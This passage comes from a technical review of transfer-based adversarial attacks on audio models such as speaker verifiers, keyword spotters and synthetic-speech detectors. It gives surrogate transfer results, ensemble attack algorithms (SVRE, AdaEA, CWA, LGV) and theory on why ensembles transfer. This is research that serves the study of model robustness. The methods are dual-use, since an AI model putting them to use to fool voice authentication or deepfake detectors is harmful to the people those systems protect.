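| MelStyleEncoder | 86% | 96% | (11%) | 97% |

The x-vector network was the best surrogate for every target. Perturbations made on it fooled ECAPA-TDNN on about 68% of the recordings that ECAPA-TDNN had identified correctly without them. The transfer rate in the opposite direction was about 23%.

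Nakamura and colleagues suggest several reasons. The x-vector embedding has 512 numbers, compared with 192 for ECAPA-TDNN and 128 for MelStyleEncoder, and may represent a voice more generally. The x-vector network is also simpler, so an attack on it may alter basic patterns that the later designs process too, while an attack on ECAPA-TDNN may exploit components that the x-vector network lacks. MelStyleEncoder learned a different task from the other two. These explanations fit the results, but three surrogates are too few to distinguish between them.

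The loudness of the perturbations probably contributed as well. Perturbations made on ECAPA-TDNN degraded the recordings least, although ε was the same for every surrogate. Loudness can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations made on MelStyleEncoder distorted the signal about as much as those made on the x-vector network but transferred far less.

More attack steps improved transfer here, whereas they reduced it for the image attacks that Dong and colleagues studied. After 20 steps on the x-vector network, its accuracy had fallen to 8%, but ECAPA-TDNN's was still 89%. After 100 steps, ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy had fallen to 32%. The measured sound quality also fell over these steps, so the perturbation was apparently getting louder within its limit.

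### Speaker recognition with different training data

*Who is Real Bob?* comes closest to separating architecture from training data. The systems it tested identified which of five enrolled speakers was talking, or rejected the voice as a stranger's. Enrolling a speaker means storing an embedding or a voice model made from that person's recordings. The attack, FAKEBOB, estimates gradients from the scores that the surrogate gives to many trial inputs. It was targeted, so it succeeded only if the system accepted a stranger as one particular speaker.

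One surrogate was an i-vector system, and the other was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older method that describes the features of a voice with overlapping bell curves. Every example made with the i-vector surrogate transferred to another i-vector system that differed in one setting. When the target differed in its training data instead, 67.5% transferred.

Adversarial examples transferred much better from the GMM to i-vector systems than in the other direction. Examples made on the GMM were identified as the chosen speaker 62% of the time by an i-vector system trained on the same data, and 48% of the time by one trained on different data. Examples made on the i-vector system worked only 5% of the time on the GMM and 40% of the time on an x-vector system.

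These percentages appear to come from a few dozen clips each, so the gap between 67.5% and 62% means little. The perturbations were also loud, with ε = 0.05 and SNRs of roughly 6 to 10 dB.

The attack continued past the point where the surrogate would accept the voice, up to a set margin. In one pair of i-vector systems, transfer rose quickly with this margin and reached 100%, which agrees with the boundary measurements of Tramèr and colleagues on images. The margin may also explain some of the asymmetry between the GMM and the i-vector system. Relative to the acceptance threshold, it was much larger for the GMM (a margin of 3 and a threshold of 0.091) than for the i-vector system (a margin of 5 and a threshold of 1.45).

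Kreuk and colleagues made adversarial examples on a mel-spectrogram model trained on the speech collection NTIMIT, then tested them on an MFCC model trained on another collection, YOHO, so the models differed in both features and training data. Accuracy fell from 81.55% on reconstructed clean speech to 58.93% on adversarial speech, a drop of 22.6 points. When the two models differed only in their features, the drop was 18.75 points. The two experiments used different recordings, so the small difference between the drops isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that different training data protected the target.

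### When speaker attacks hardly transfer

Results from other speaker systems are much lower. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates under 6% on most targets for attacks from one surrogate, even when the surrogate and target shared their architecture, training data, acoustic features and scoring method, all of which usually help transfer.

They attribute the failure to overfitting. The attack can adjust a very large number of samples in a recording, which gives it many ways to fool one particular model. The arithmetic of gradient alignment implies that a longer input should also help transfer, but it doesn't by itself predict which effect is larger.

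The difference from the 100% in *Who is Real Bob?* has at least two possible causes. First, the earlier attack used a loud perturbation and a large margin. Second, the surrogate and the target enrolled the five speakers from the same recordings, as in the other earlier transfer tests that Chen and colleagues reviewed. These recordings are shared data, separate from the encoder's training data, and an outside attacker would often have to find other recordings of the same people.

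*AdvSV* (2023) also measured low transfer from a single surrogate. Attacks made on RawNet succeeded 10.6% of the time on ECAPA-TDNN, 8.8% on a ResNet and 14.1% on an x-vector network, compared with nearly 100% on RawNet itself. RawNet takes raw audio, while the other three normally take spectral features, so the input representation may have limited transfer as much as the architecture did.

### The same attack on three tasks

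Deng and colleagues ran the basic iterative attack on one surrogate for each of three tasks, with ε = 0.03 and 30 steps. For each task, the surrogate and both targets were trained on the same dataset.

In keyword spotting, perturbations computed on BC-ResNet, a convolutional network, caused error rates of 43.0% on Wav2KWS and 50.3% on KWT, which have different architectures. Without an attack, Wav2KWS already misclassified 13.7% of commands and KWT 0.3%. Among the commands that each model had classified correctly, the transfer rates were therefore at least 34% and 50%. Adding gradients from phoneme-shuffled copies of the commands raised them to at least 49% and 58%.

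The same attack transferred far less well in speech recognition. Perturbations made on a wav2vec recognizer raised that recognizer's word error rate to 144%, but raised those of two other recognizers only from 2.0% to 12.4% and from 2.9% to 15.8%. All three were trained on LibriSpeech, so shared training data did little to help transfer. The difference between the tasks fits the earlier comparison of labels and transcripts, since a single wrong label is a complete success in keyword spotting.

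The speaker verification result is harder to compare. Deng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and perturbed recordings. It fell to 0.05 on the HuBERT surrogate, but only to 0.65 on ECAPA-TDNN and 0.67 on a ResNet. A verification system accepts a voice when the similarity exceeds a threshold, so we can't tell from these averages how many recordings the targets would have rejected.

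### Detectors of synthetic speech

*MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports little transfer on some inputs even with an unusually good surrogate, a version of the speech encoder WavLM fine-tuned on the same training set as the paper's detector, TruMix. TruMix judges the voice and the background of a recording separately and sorts recordings into eight types, such as a synthetic voice over real street noise.

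Zheng and colleagues tried to make TruMix classify recordings with synthetic parts as entirely genuine. Their attack could change each sample by at most 0.002, which gave an average SNR of about 35 dB. They ran 1,000 attacks on each of four types of recording, using only recordings that TruMix had classified correctly.

| Recording | What the attack had to change | TruMix gave the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
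| real voice, synthetic background | verdict on the background | 0.90% |
| synthetic voice, synthetic background | both verdicts | 0.90% |
| synthetic voice, real background | verdict on the voice | 25.40% |
| synthetic voice alone | verdict on the voice | 23.10% |

The transferred attack averaged 12.58%, compared with 95.38% for a direct attack on TruMix with the same budget. It sometimes changed the classification of the voice but almost never that of the background.

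Zheng and colleagues think this is because the surrogate mainly represents speech. An attack can hardly alter cues that the surrogate hasn't learned. Their measurements support this explanation, since a WavLM classifier of this kind had an equal error rate of 12.9% on voices and 38.6% on backgrounds (guessing would give 50%).

Another possible reason is that TruMix also contains a WavLM encoder, which contributes to its classification of the voice but not of the background. The attacks therefore transferred almost only where the surrogate and target used the same kind of encoder. Testing a surrogate that recognizes synthetic backgrounds well but uses an unrelated encoder would help to separate the two explanations.

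Zheng and colleagues also report that only 1.13% of the transferred attacks were usable, meaning they produced the chosen label and preserved the words, the speaker's voice and the sound quality. This figure probably understates the threat. They used a speech recognizer to check whether the words were preserved, and its average score was 52%. The score was still only 61% in a direct attack with a quarter of the budget, so much of the loss may come from recordings that were hard to transcribe even before the attack.

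Detectors can also share weaknesses to speech that contains no added noise. *FoeGlass* (2026) searches for synthetic speech that one detector accepts as real, then tests it on other detectors. In almost all cases, this speech fooled the other detectors more often than speech produced without the search. Detectors trained on the ASVspoof5 dataset were relatively resistant to speech from one synthesizer, VITS, because that dataset includes VITS samples. This result may not extend to adversarial noise, since learning to recognize a particular synthesizer is different from resisting a perturbation.

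### One perturbation for many sounds

Abdoli and colleagues tested universal perturbations on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds with ten labels. They computed each perturbation from 1,000 training clips and added it to 874 held-out test clips.

Their first method is greedy. It goes through the clips one at a time, and whenever the current perturbation fails on a clip, it adds the smallest extra noise that would make the model mislabel that clip. The second, called the penalty method, works on batches of clips and minimizes

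20 · log₁₀(RMS of v) + c · max( f_y(x + v) − maxⱼ≠y fⱼ(x + v), −κ )

Here v is the universal perturbation, f_y is the logit of the correct label, and the constant c balances the two terms. The first term keeps the noise quiet. The second falls as another label's logit rises relative to f_y, and stops falling once that logit exceeds f_y by κ.

On the models they attacked directly, perturbations from the penalty method changed the label of 83% to 92% of the test clips. The greedy method did worse, at 41% to 89%. It fooled one network on 91% of the clips used to compute the perturbation but only 41% of new ones, so an attack can overfit to the clips used to compute it as well as to its surrogate. Penalty-method perturbations computed from a single clip fooled one network on an average of 70% of the test clips, at an SNR of 18.5 dB.

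Abdoli and colleagues tested whether the same noise also fools other models, using five waveform models all trained on UrbanSound8K. The last column below shows the average over the four networks not used to compute the perturbation, for untargeted attacks with the penalty method.

| Surrogate | Average SNR | Success on the surrogate | Average success on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENVnet-V2 | 18.7 dB | 83% | 47% |
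| 1D CNN with a learned first layer | 20.4 dB | 88% | 49% |
| 1D CNN with fixed gammatone filters | 20.6 dB | 86% | 52% |
| SincNet + VGG19 | 23.6 dB | 87% | 24% |
| SincNet | 30.0 dB | 92% | 15% |

The three loudest perturbations transferred two to three times as often as the two quietest. A little noise was enough to fool SincNet, so the perturbations made for it were quiet and rarely affected the other networks. The louder perturbations made for other networks easily fooled SincNet. Some of these errors might also occur with random noise, as they did in the 2019 experiments of Subramanian and colleagues.

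The two 1D CNNs share every layer except the first, and each was the best surrogate for the other. In that role, they outperformed ENVnet-V2, which has a different design, by only three to six percentage points, although ENVnet-V2's perturbation was slightly louder.

Targeted attacks show most clearly that a perturbation can work on many sounds without working on many models. On new sounds, the penalty method produced the chosen label for 85% to 97% of test clips, compared with 67% to 90% for the greedy method. But on other networks it averaged 13%, compared with 27% for the greedy method, at broadly similar SNRs. If these figures are averages over all ten target labels, as in the paper's main results, a silent perturbation would score 10%, so the penalty method's universal perturbations barely transferred.

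### Architecture, encoder or training data

The table lists the comparable single-surrogate results. Percentages are untargeted transfer rates unless the table mentions a chosen speaker or label, or gives accuracy instead. The figures for Abdoli and colleagues include every change of label. "Same" and "different" refer to the data used to train the two models, not to the sounds used in the attack.

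| Study | Surrogate → target | Training data | Limit on the perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | x-vector → ECAPA-TDNN | same | ε = 0.001 | 68% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | ECAPA-TDNN → x-vector | same | ε = 0.001 | 23% |
| *Who is Real Bob?* | i-vector → i-vector | different | ε = 0.05 | 67.5%, chosen speaker |
| *Who is Real Bob?* | GMM → i-vector | same | ε = 0.05 | 62%, chosen speaker |
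| *Who is Real Bob?* | GMM → i-vector | different | ε = 0.05 | 48%, chosen speaker |
| *Who is Real Bob?* | i-vector → GMM | same | ε = 0.05 | 5%, chosen speaker |
| Kreuk and colleagues | mel model → MFCC model | different | one step on the features | accuracy from 82% to 59% |
| Deng and colleagues | BC-ResNet → Wav2KWS and KWT | same | ε = 0.03 | at least 34% and 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | WavLM → TruMix | same | ε = 0.002 | 0.9% to 25.4%, chosen label |
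| Abdoli and colleagues | each of five waveform models → the others | same | one perturbation for all clips, SNR 19–30 dB | 10% to 70% |

Only one row, the transfer between i-vector systems, changes the training data alone. The comparison between the GMM and the second i-vector system changes the architecture and the data, and Kreuk and colleagues change the features and the data. The speaker encoders differ in both architecture and embedding size, and MelStyleEncoder also differs in its original task.

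Transfer does not require shared training data, since attacks transferred without it in *Who is Real Bob?* and in the work of Kreuk and colleagues. TruMix's verdicts on backgrounds show that sharing training data does not guarantee transfer either. According to Chen and colleagues in *QFA2SR*, sharing both training data and architecture may not be enough, and *SoK* reaches the same conclusion about speech recognizers.

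Nafez and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly, again in speech recognition. They normally trained the surrogate on a different speech collection from the target's. When they trained one on the target's own data, changing only the random seed, its attacks were still weaker than a direct attack on the target. They conclude that separate training runs produce models different enough to limit transfer, even when the data match. The surrogate and the target both started from the same public recognizer, so the experiment can't show how much data would matter between models with nothing else in common.

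Architecture has a larger effect in some comparisons, but architectural similarity can't explain asymmetries such as the one between the GMM and the i-vector system. The loudness of the perturbation, how far the attack goes past the surrogate's boundary, and how easily the target's output changes can all differ between the two directions of transfer, and few of these studies hold them constant.

A shared encoder fits the pattern best, though mainly in speech. It would explain why TruMix was vulnerable on voices but not on backgrounds, and why the wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and Raj tested were vulnerable to one another. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) found that attacks on singing-deepfake detectors transferred poorly from surrogates in one encoder family to a target in another. But models with the same pretrained encoder share its architecture, starting weights and pretraining data,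 so this evidence doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

The largest attempt to separate these factors uses images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors of fake images in 3,540 surrogate-target pairs for each attack. Transfer increased when the two detectors shared a backbone, the main network that extracts their features, and when they shared training or pretraining data. The most important factor was an identical backbone under one attack, and shared pretraining and training data under another. There may therefore be no single ranking of architecture and data for audio either, where nobody has run a comparison of this size. According to the paper, a low success rate from one surrogate can also hide weaknesses that other surrogates would expose, and Zheng and colleagues tested TruMix with only one surrogate.

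## How one perturbation is computed against several surrogates

An ensemble attack produces one perturbation per sound, but the gradient at each step comes from several models instead of one. Researchers developed the methods below on image classifiers, and all success rates in this section are for images.

### From several models to one gradient

Suppose an attacker has K surrogates and has reached the altered sound xₜ. The next step of the attack has three parts:

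1. Every surrogate receives xₜ and produces its logits.
2. The attack combines the outputs into a single loss, in which surrogate k has the weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1 and are usually all equal.
3. The gradient of this loss passes back through every surrogate to the waveform, and the attack updates xₜ as it would with one surrogate.

The surrogates can take different inputs because each one's gradient, once carried back to the waveform, has one entry per audio sample.

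The attack can combine the models' losses, their probabilities or their logits:

losses: L = Σₖ wₖ · (−log pₖ)

probabilities: L = −log( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ )

logits: L = −log softmax( Σₖ wₖ · lₖ )_y

Here pₖ is the probability that surrogate k assigns to the correct label y, and lₖ is its full list of logits. Only the third method requires the surrogates to have the same list of labels, since the other two use only the probability of the correct label.

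Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* to make targeted examples transfer. They tested five ImageNet networks. Examples made on a single network produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time, while examples made on four networks did so on the fifth between 11% and 46% of the time. The ensemble's perturbations were about a third larger, but Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they enlarged the single-surrogate ones.

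Their formula averages probabilities, but in practice they used Adam to compute a separate update for each network and added the four updates. Adam is a training algorithm that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so this method, unlike plain averaging, gives every network a step of roughly similar size.

### How one surrogate can dominate

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Take two surrogates, A and B, that choose only between "cello" and "clarinet". A scores our recording one point higher for "cello", a probability of 73%, and B scores it five points higher, a probability of 99.3%. The attack tries to lower both leads. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of each surrogate's lead by a factor that depends on how the attack combines the models:

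losses: wₖ · (1 − pₖ)

probabilities: wₖ · pₖ · (1 − pₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ

logits: wₖ · (1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the probability computed from the averaged logits. The table gives each surrogate's share of the total factor, first at the start and then at a later point where A strongly prefers "clarinet" but B still prefers "cello".

| Lead of "cello" | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
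| A: 1, B: 5 | A 98%, B 2% | A 97%, B 3% | A 50%, B 50% |
| A: −5, B: 3 | A 95%, B 5% | A 13%, B 87% | A 50%, B 50% |

For example, suppose the recording has only two samples. Raising either sample by one unit lowers A's lead by 1. Raising the first sample increases B's lead by 2, while raising the second lowers it by 1.

With averaged losses, A's factor is 0.134 and B's is 0.003. The combined slope for the first sample is 0.134 × 1 − 0.003 × 2, which is positive, so the attack raises that sample. It also raises the second. A step of 0.1 lowers A's lead from 1 to 0.8 but raises B's from 5 to 5.1. With averaged logits, the factors are equal, so B's steeper slope determines the direction of the change to the first sample. The attack lowers that sample and raises the second, and the same step reduces B's lead from 5 to 4.7 but leaves A's at 1. Averaging logits keeps the less confident model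 from dominating, but the model with steeper logits can then dominate.

The methods also behave differently once A has changed its label. With averaged losses, the attack still targets mainly A, because −log p has no upper limit. With averaged probabilities, it shifts toward B. With averaged logits, "clarinet" already has a one-point lead in the combined output, even though B alone still outputs "cello".

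Results were also uneven in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When VGG-16 was one of the four surrogates, it gave the chosen label to 97% to 99% of the images, while GoogLeNet in the same role gave it to only 63% to 77%. The objective rewards success on the combined model and doesn't require every surrogate to produce the label.

Dong and colleagues compared the three methods on four networks, attacking three at a time and testing on the fourth. The figures below are averages over the four held-out networks.

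| Attack | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 36.9% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ten steps | 49.8% | 50.8% | 57.8% |
| ten steps with momentum | 72.6% | 75.4% | 78.8% |

Logits gave the best result on every held-out network. Dong and colleagues think logits retain finer detail about each model's output. The toy example suggests logits may also work better because a confident surrogate keeps its influence.

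The weights can also be unequal. Dong and colleagues won the untargeted part of a 2017 attack competition with an entry that gave seven networks equal weights and an eighth a quarter as much.

All three methods take the same amount of computation. Each step requires K gradient computations, one for each of the K surrogates, and each consists of one forward and one backward pass. Ten steps on four surrogates therefore require 40 gradient computations.

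### Variance reduction

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that averaging ignores how much the surrogates' gradients differ, so the perturbation can overfit to the particular ensemble. Their method, SVRE, adapts a technique for training networks on small random samples of data, replacing the training examples with surrogates.

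At each step, SVRE computes the average gradient at xₜ, called ḡ. It then makes a scratch copy z of the sound and updates the copy M times. For each update it picks a surrogate k at random and computes

g̃ = ∇Lₖ(z) − ( ∇Lₖ(xₜ) − ḡ )

G̃ ← μ · G̃ + g̃

z ← Π[ z + β · sign(G̃) ]

Here β is the inner step size, and the running total G̃ starts at zero. After M updates, SVRE discards the copy and adds G̃ to the attack's main momentum total. It then moves the real sound by α in the direction of that total's signs.

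Subtracting the term in brackets removes the chosen surrogate's deviation from the average at xₜ. Suppose surrogate k's slope for one sample is 5 at xₜ, and the average slope is 2. If surrogate k's slope at the copy's new position is 6, the corrected slope is 6 − (5 − 2) = 3, which is the average plus the change in surrogate k's slope since xₜ. Without the correction, each update to the copy would follow the chosen surrogate's slope alone.

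If ḡ is the mean of the individual loss gradients, the corrected gradient, averaged over many random choices, equals the true average gradient at z. This may not hold if ḡ comes from averaged logits, which the algorithm also allows.

Each step of SVRE takes K + 2M gradient computations, where K is the number of surrogates. Xiong and colleagues set M to 4K, so SVRE computes nine times as many gradients as plain averaging. With loss averaging, an implementation that stored each surrogate's gradient at xₜ could avoid nearly half of these computations.

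With each of four ImageNet networks held out in turn, SVRE raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0% when the main attack did not use momentum, and from 84.1% to 93.6% when it did. Adding SVRE to a much stronger attack that also altered the input images raised the rate by only about one point, because that attack already succeeded 97.1% of the time.

To check whether SVRE's gain came from its extra computation, Xiong and colleagues ran the plain momentum ensemble for more steps, up to 360 gradient computations in total. Its success on held-out models fell gradually and stayed well below SVRE's. This rules out extra steps as the explanation, but they are a poor use of computation if the attack is already overfitting. Using the same number of gradient computations on altered copies of the input would be a harder test.

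### Adaptive weights

SVRE still treats the surrogates as equally useful. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, instead give more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. Their method, AdaEA, takes a trial step along each surrogate's own gradient gᵢ and measures the resulting loss on every surrogate k:

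s(k, i) = Lₖ( xₜ + α · sign(gᵢ) )

ρᵢ = β / (K − 1) · Σ over k ≠ i of s(k, i) / s(k, k)

Each ratio compares surrogate i's trial step with the step given by surrogate k's own gradient, both measured on surrogate k. A softmax over the values of ρ gives the new weights, and β controls how strongly they respond to differences in ρ.

Chen, Yin and colleagues use β = 10, which turns modest differences between ratios into large differences between weights. If the average ratios for three surrogates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, their weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. By design, the surrogate whose gradient does the most damage to the others dominates the update.

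AdaEA also has a filter for disagreement. At each pixel, every surrogate's gradient has three numbers, one per colour, and the filter computes the average cosine between these short lists across pairs of surrogates. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the combined gradient to zero:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( B ⊗ ∇L(Σₖ wₖ · lₖ) ) ]

B is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A pixel with a zero doesn't move in that step.

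A mono waveform has only one number per sample, so each cosine would be +1 or −1. With three surrogates, a two-to-one split in sign gives an average cosine of −0.33, so the filter would freeze every sample on which the three didn't all agree. Audio would therefore need a different threshold, or a comparison over short stretches of sound.

As written, each step with K surrogates takes K gradients for the trial steps, K² forward passes to test them and another K gradients for the weighted combination. With four surrogates, that is eight gradients and 16 forward passes. Reusing the first four gradients in a sum with the new weights would avoid computing the second four, but the result would no longer be the same as averaging logits.

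The surrogates in the experiments were two convolutional networks and two small vision transformers, which compare patches of an image through attention. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA's average success rate was more than 15 points above SVRE's, while SVRE's was about three points above that of plain averaging. The comparison may be unfair to SVRE. Chen, Yin and colleagues report setting its inner loop to four updates, and if that is the total, it is a quarter of the 16 that Xiong and colleagues used with four surrogates.

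### Flat regions and agreeing gradients

AdaEA changes the weights at the current point, whereas the Common Weakness Attack (CWA) looks for a better point. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound that favours perturbed inputs that are close to a local maximum of each surrogate's loss and around which the surrogates' losses are flat. The bound assumes that flatness and distance from the maximum are uncorrelated.

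To find flat regions, CWA starts each step by moving a copy of the input backwards, to a place where the attack is weaker:

z₀ = Π[ xₜ − r · sign(∇L(Σₖ wₖ · lₖ)) ]

It then computes the attack's gradients from z₀. Raising the loss at a weak point nearby favours broad plateaus of high loss over narrow peaks. This is sharpness-aware minimization, applied to the input instead of the model's weights. In experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, applying it to the weights also made surrogates more transferable.

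The second part of CWA visits the surrogates one after another:

m̂ ← μ · m̂ + ∇Lₖ(zₖ₋₁) / ‖∇Lₖ(zₖ₋₁)‖

zₖ = Π[ zₖ₋₁ + β · m̂ ]

After the last surrogate, CWA adds the total move, z_K − xₜ, to its main momentum and updates xₜ by α along the signs.

Visiting the surrogates in sequence encourages agreement because each gradient depends on the steps before it. Take two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂ and leave out the momentum and the division by length. After a step along g₁, the second surrogate's gradient is about g₂ + β · H₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total move is

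β · (g₁ + g₂) + ½ · β² · ∇(g₁ · g₂)

The first term is the ordinary sum of gradients. The second moves the attack toward inputs where the two gradients align, as measured by a larger dot product, and the attack does this without computing second derivatives. The published algorithm visits the surrogates in a fixed order, so this averaging is an idealization.

Dividing by the gradient's length turns the dot product into a cosine and stops a surrogate with large gradients from dominating. In the two-sample example, A's loss gradient is about 25 times as long as B's, but after this division both would contribute equally to the inner momentum.

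Chen, Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as surrogates. They argue that in a plain average, the other surrogates outweigh the one that most resembles the target. CWA outperformed the momentum attack with averaged logits by about 30 points on advanced defended models, some of which belonged to the same families as the adversarially trained surrogates.

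CWA takes 2K gradient computations per step, twice as many as plain averaging. With only five steps, which require as much computation as ten steps of the momentum attack, it had a higher average success rate than the other attacks did at any number of steps tested. But the second K gradients must be computed in sequence, so CWA can take more than twice as long on hardware that would otherwise process the surrogates in parallel.

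They also tested CWA on object detectors, which locate things in a picture, using one printed-style patch for many images. They report that CWA lowered the average detection score to 9.85 out of 100, compared with 31.48 for averaged losses. Those averages include the two surrogate detectors, but the gain remains on the six held-out ones, where the scores are 12.4 and 37.4.

| Method | Cost of one step | With four surrogates |
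|---|---|---|
| plain averaging | K gradients | 4 gradients |
| SVRE | K + 2M gradients | 36 gradients |
| AdaEA | 2K gradients and K² forward passes | 8 gradients and 16 forward passes |
| CWA | 2K gradients | 8 gradients |

### Making an ensemble from one network

The surrogates must also be trained, which can take far longer than the attack. Several methods reduce the training needed by making variants of one trained network.

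The simplest method, from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018), adds dropout to every block of a trained network. Each random choice of disabled units defines a slightly different "ghost" network. The attack can use a new ghost at every step, so it needs only one gradient per step and no further training. Another version randomly changes the strength of the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

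Dropout prevents the perturbation from relying on any one internal unit. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) describes this effect as weaker interactions, meaning that the parts of the perturbation depend less on one another to work. The ghosts still share the same weights, architecture, training data and input representation, so they can omit features that the original network learned but can't add any that it missed.

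Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in a training run, so they differ from one another. The attack can use one checkpoint per step, and this requires no extra training if the developer has kept them. However, training usually ends with a low learning rate, so the weights change little between late checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints differ more but are usually less accurate.

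Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, create more varied checkpoints on purpose. They take a fully trained network and continue training it for 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, at a constant high learning rate. In their ResNet-50 experiments, this was half the rate at the start of ordinary training. The high rate moves the weights out of the original solution and across the region around it. They save the weights four times per epoch, so ten epochs give 40 models. The attack shuffles them and uses a different one at each step:

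xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ; wₜ)) ]

where wₜ is now the set of weights for step t. Each step costs one gradient, whatever the number of saved models.

Gubri and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 ImageNet pictures that all eight targets had classified correctly. The table gives untargeted success rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate, without momentum. The ResNet-50 target was trained separately from the surrogate.

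| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| random noise added to the weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| ghost networks | 63.9% | 24.8% | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| one network with the average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| all LGV models, one per step | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

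Ghost networks were only slightly better than adding random noise to the weights. Adding dropout to the LGV models made the attack a little worse, and Gubri and colleagues think dropout takes little compute but poorly approximates moving through weight space.

Variety among the LGV models can't account for the whole gain, because a single network with their averaged weights achieved more than half of it, going from 23.1% to 50.3%. Gubri and colleagues found that LGV reaches flatter regions of the training loss and that the resulting adversarial examples lie in flatter regions too. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from a smoother surrogate, as in the single-surrogate experiments.

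LGV's success rate also falls from 95.4% on another ResNet-50 to 25.3% on Inception v3, because the saved models share an architecture. Randomly resizing and padding the pictures during the attack adds input variety that the LGV models lack and, together with momentum, raised the success rate on Inception v3 to 45.4%.

Surrogates can also differ in how they are trained. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a small ensemble of one ordinary model, one weakly robust model and one robust model. This requires training only three separate models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that surrogates derived from an existing model are typically less effective than ordinary ones.

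Dropout, checkpoints and LGV can all turn one log-mel classifier into many, but their main limitation for audio is that every variant uses the same input representation and so discards the same phase and fine spectral detail. To include a waveform model, an attacker has to obtain or train one separately.

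## Why several surrogates transfer better than one

Plain averaging of surrogates raises success on held-out models, so part of the benefit must come from the averaging itself. The simplest explanation is that the surrogates' gradients agree where they overlap with the target's and differ elsewhere, so averaging keeps the part they share with the target and cancels much of the rest. Other explanations are based on treating the surrogates as a sample of possible models, or on the shape of the loss around the perturbed input. The theories and experiments below come from research on image classifiers.

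### Averaging gradients

As an illustration, suppose we scale every model's gradient to length 1 and split it into two perpendicular parts. The first part accounts for a fraction a of the squared length and points in a direction common to all the models, including the target. The second points in a random direction that differs from model to model. Two such gradients overlap only in the common part, so the cosine between any surrogate's gradient and the target's is a.

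When an attacker averages N surrogates, the common part keeps its length, but the random parts partly cancel. Their contribution to the squared length falls from 1 − a to (1 − a)/N. The average therefore gets shorter while its overlap with the target's gradient stays the same, and its cosine with the target's gradient is

c = a / √( a + (1 − a)/N )

Real surrogates also have things in common that the target lacks. Suppose a share b of each surrogate's squared length points in a second direction that all the surrogates share but the target does not. Averaging can't cancel this part, so

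c = a / √( a + b + (1 − a − b)/N )

The table uses a = 0.05.

| Surrogates | Cosine if b = 0 | Cosine if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 0.085 |
| 16 | 0.151 | 0.092 |
| no limit | 0.224 | 0.100 |

In the earlier cello example, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 narrowed the one-point gap between "cello" and "clarinet" by only 0.37. With b = 0, an equally loud perturbation computed on four surrogates narrows it by 0.69, and one computed on sixteen narrows it by 1.12, which changes the label. With b = 0.2, an unlimited number of surrogates would narrow it by only 0.74. These figures assume that the attack follows the average gradient. Using only the gradient's signs would lower every cosine by about a fifth, and sixteen surrogates would then not quite close the gap.

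The first few surrogates help most. With a = 0.05 and b = 0, seven surrogates bring the cosine to more than half its ceiling of 0.224, which is the square root of a. The cosine can't go higher than that because the target's gradient has a random part that no surrogate shares. Ensembles also add less, in relative terms, when one surrogate already transfers well. Four surrogates raise the cosine by 87% when a is 0.05, but only by 26%, to 0.63, when a is 0.5.

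### Surrogates as a sample of models

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, develop a more general theory that doesn't depend on how the gradients split. They treat the surrogates as a sample from a distribution of models that also contains the target, much as a pollster treats respondents as a sample of voters. For an altered input z, they define two averages:

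L_P(z) = the average loss over all models in the distribution

L_E(z) = the average loss over the N surrogates

The attacker wants a high L_P but can only compute L_E. If z* is the input within the perturbation budget that has the highest L_P, the transferability error of z is

TE(z) = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

An error of zero means no permitted perturbation would do better against the average model. Yao and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E.

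Suppose an attack finds an input with L_E = 2.9 and L_P = 2.5, while the best input has L_E = 2.6 and L_P = 3.0. The transferability error is the difference in L_P, 0.5. The attack chose the worse input because the surrogates' average was 0.4 too high for that input and 0.4 too low for the best one. If L_E and L_P never differ by more than 0.4 on any input, the error can't exceed 0.8. The proof assumes that the attack finds the highest possible L_E. A ten-step attack usually won't, and any shortfall can add to the error.

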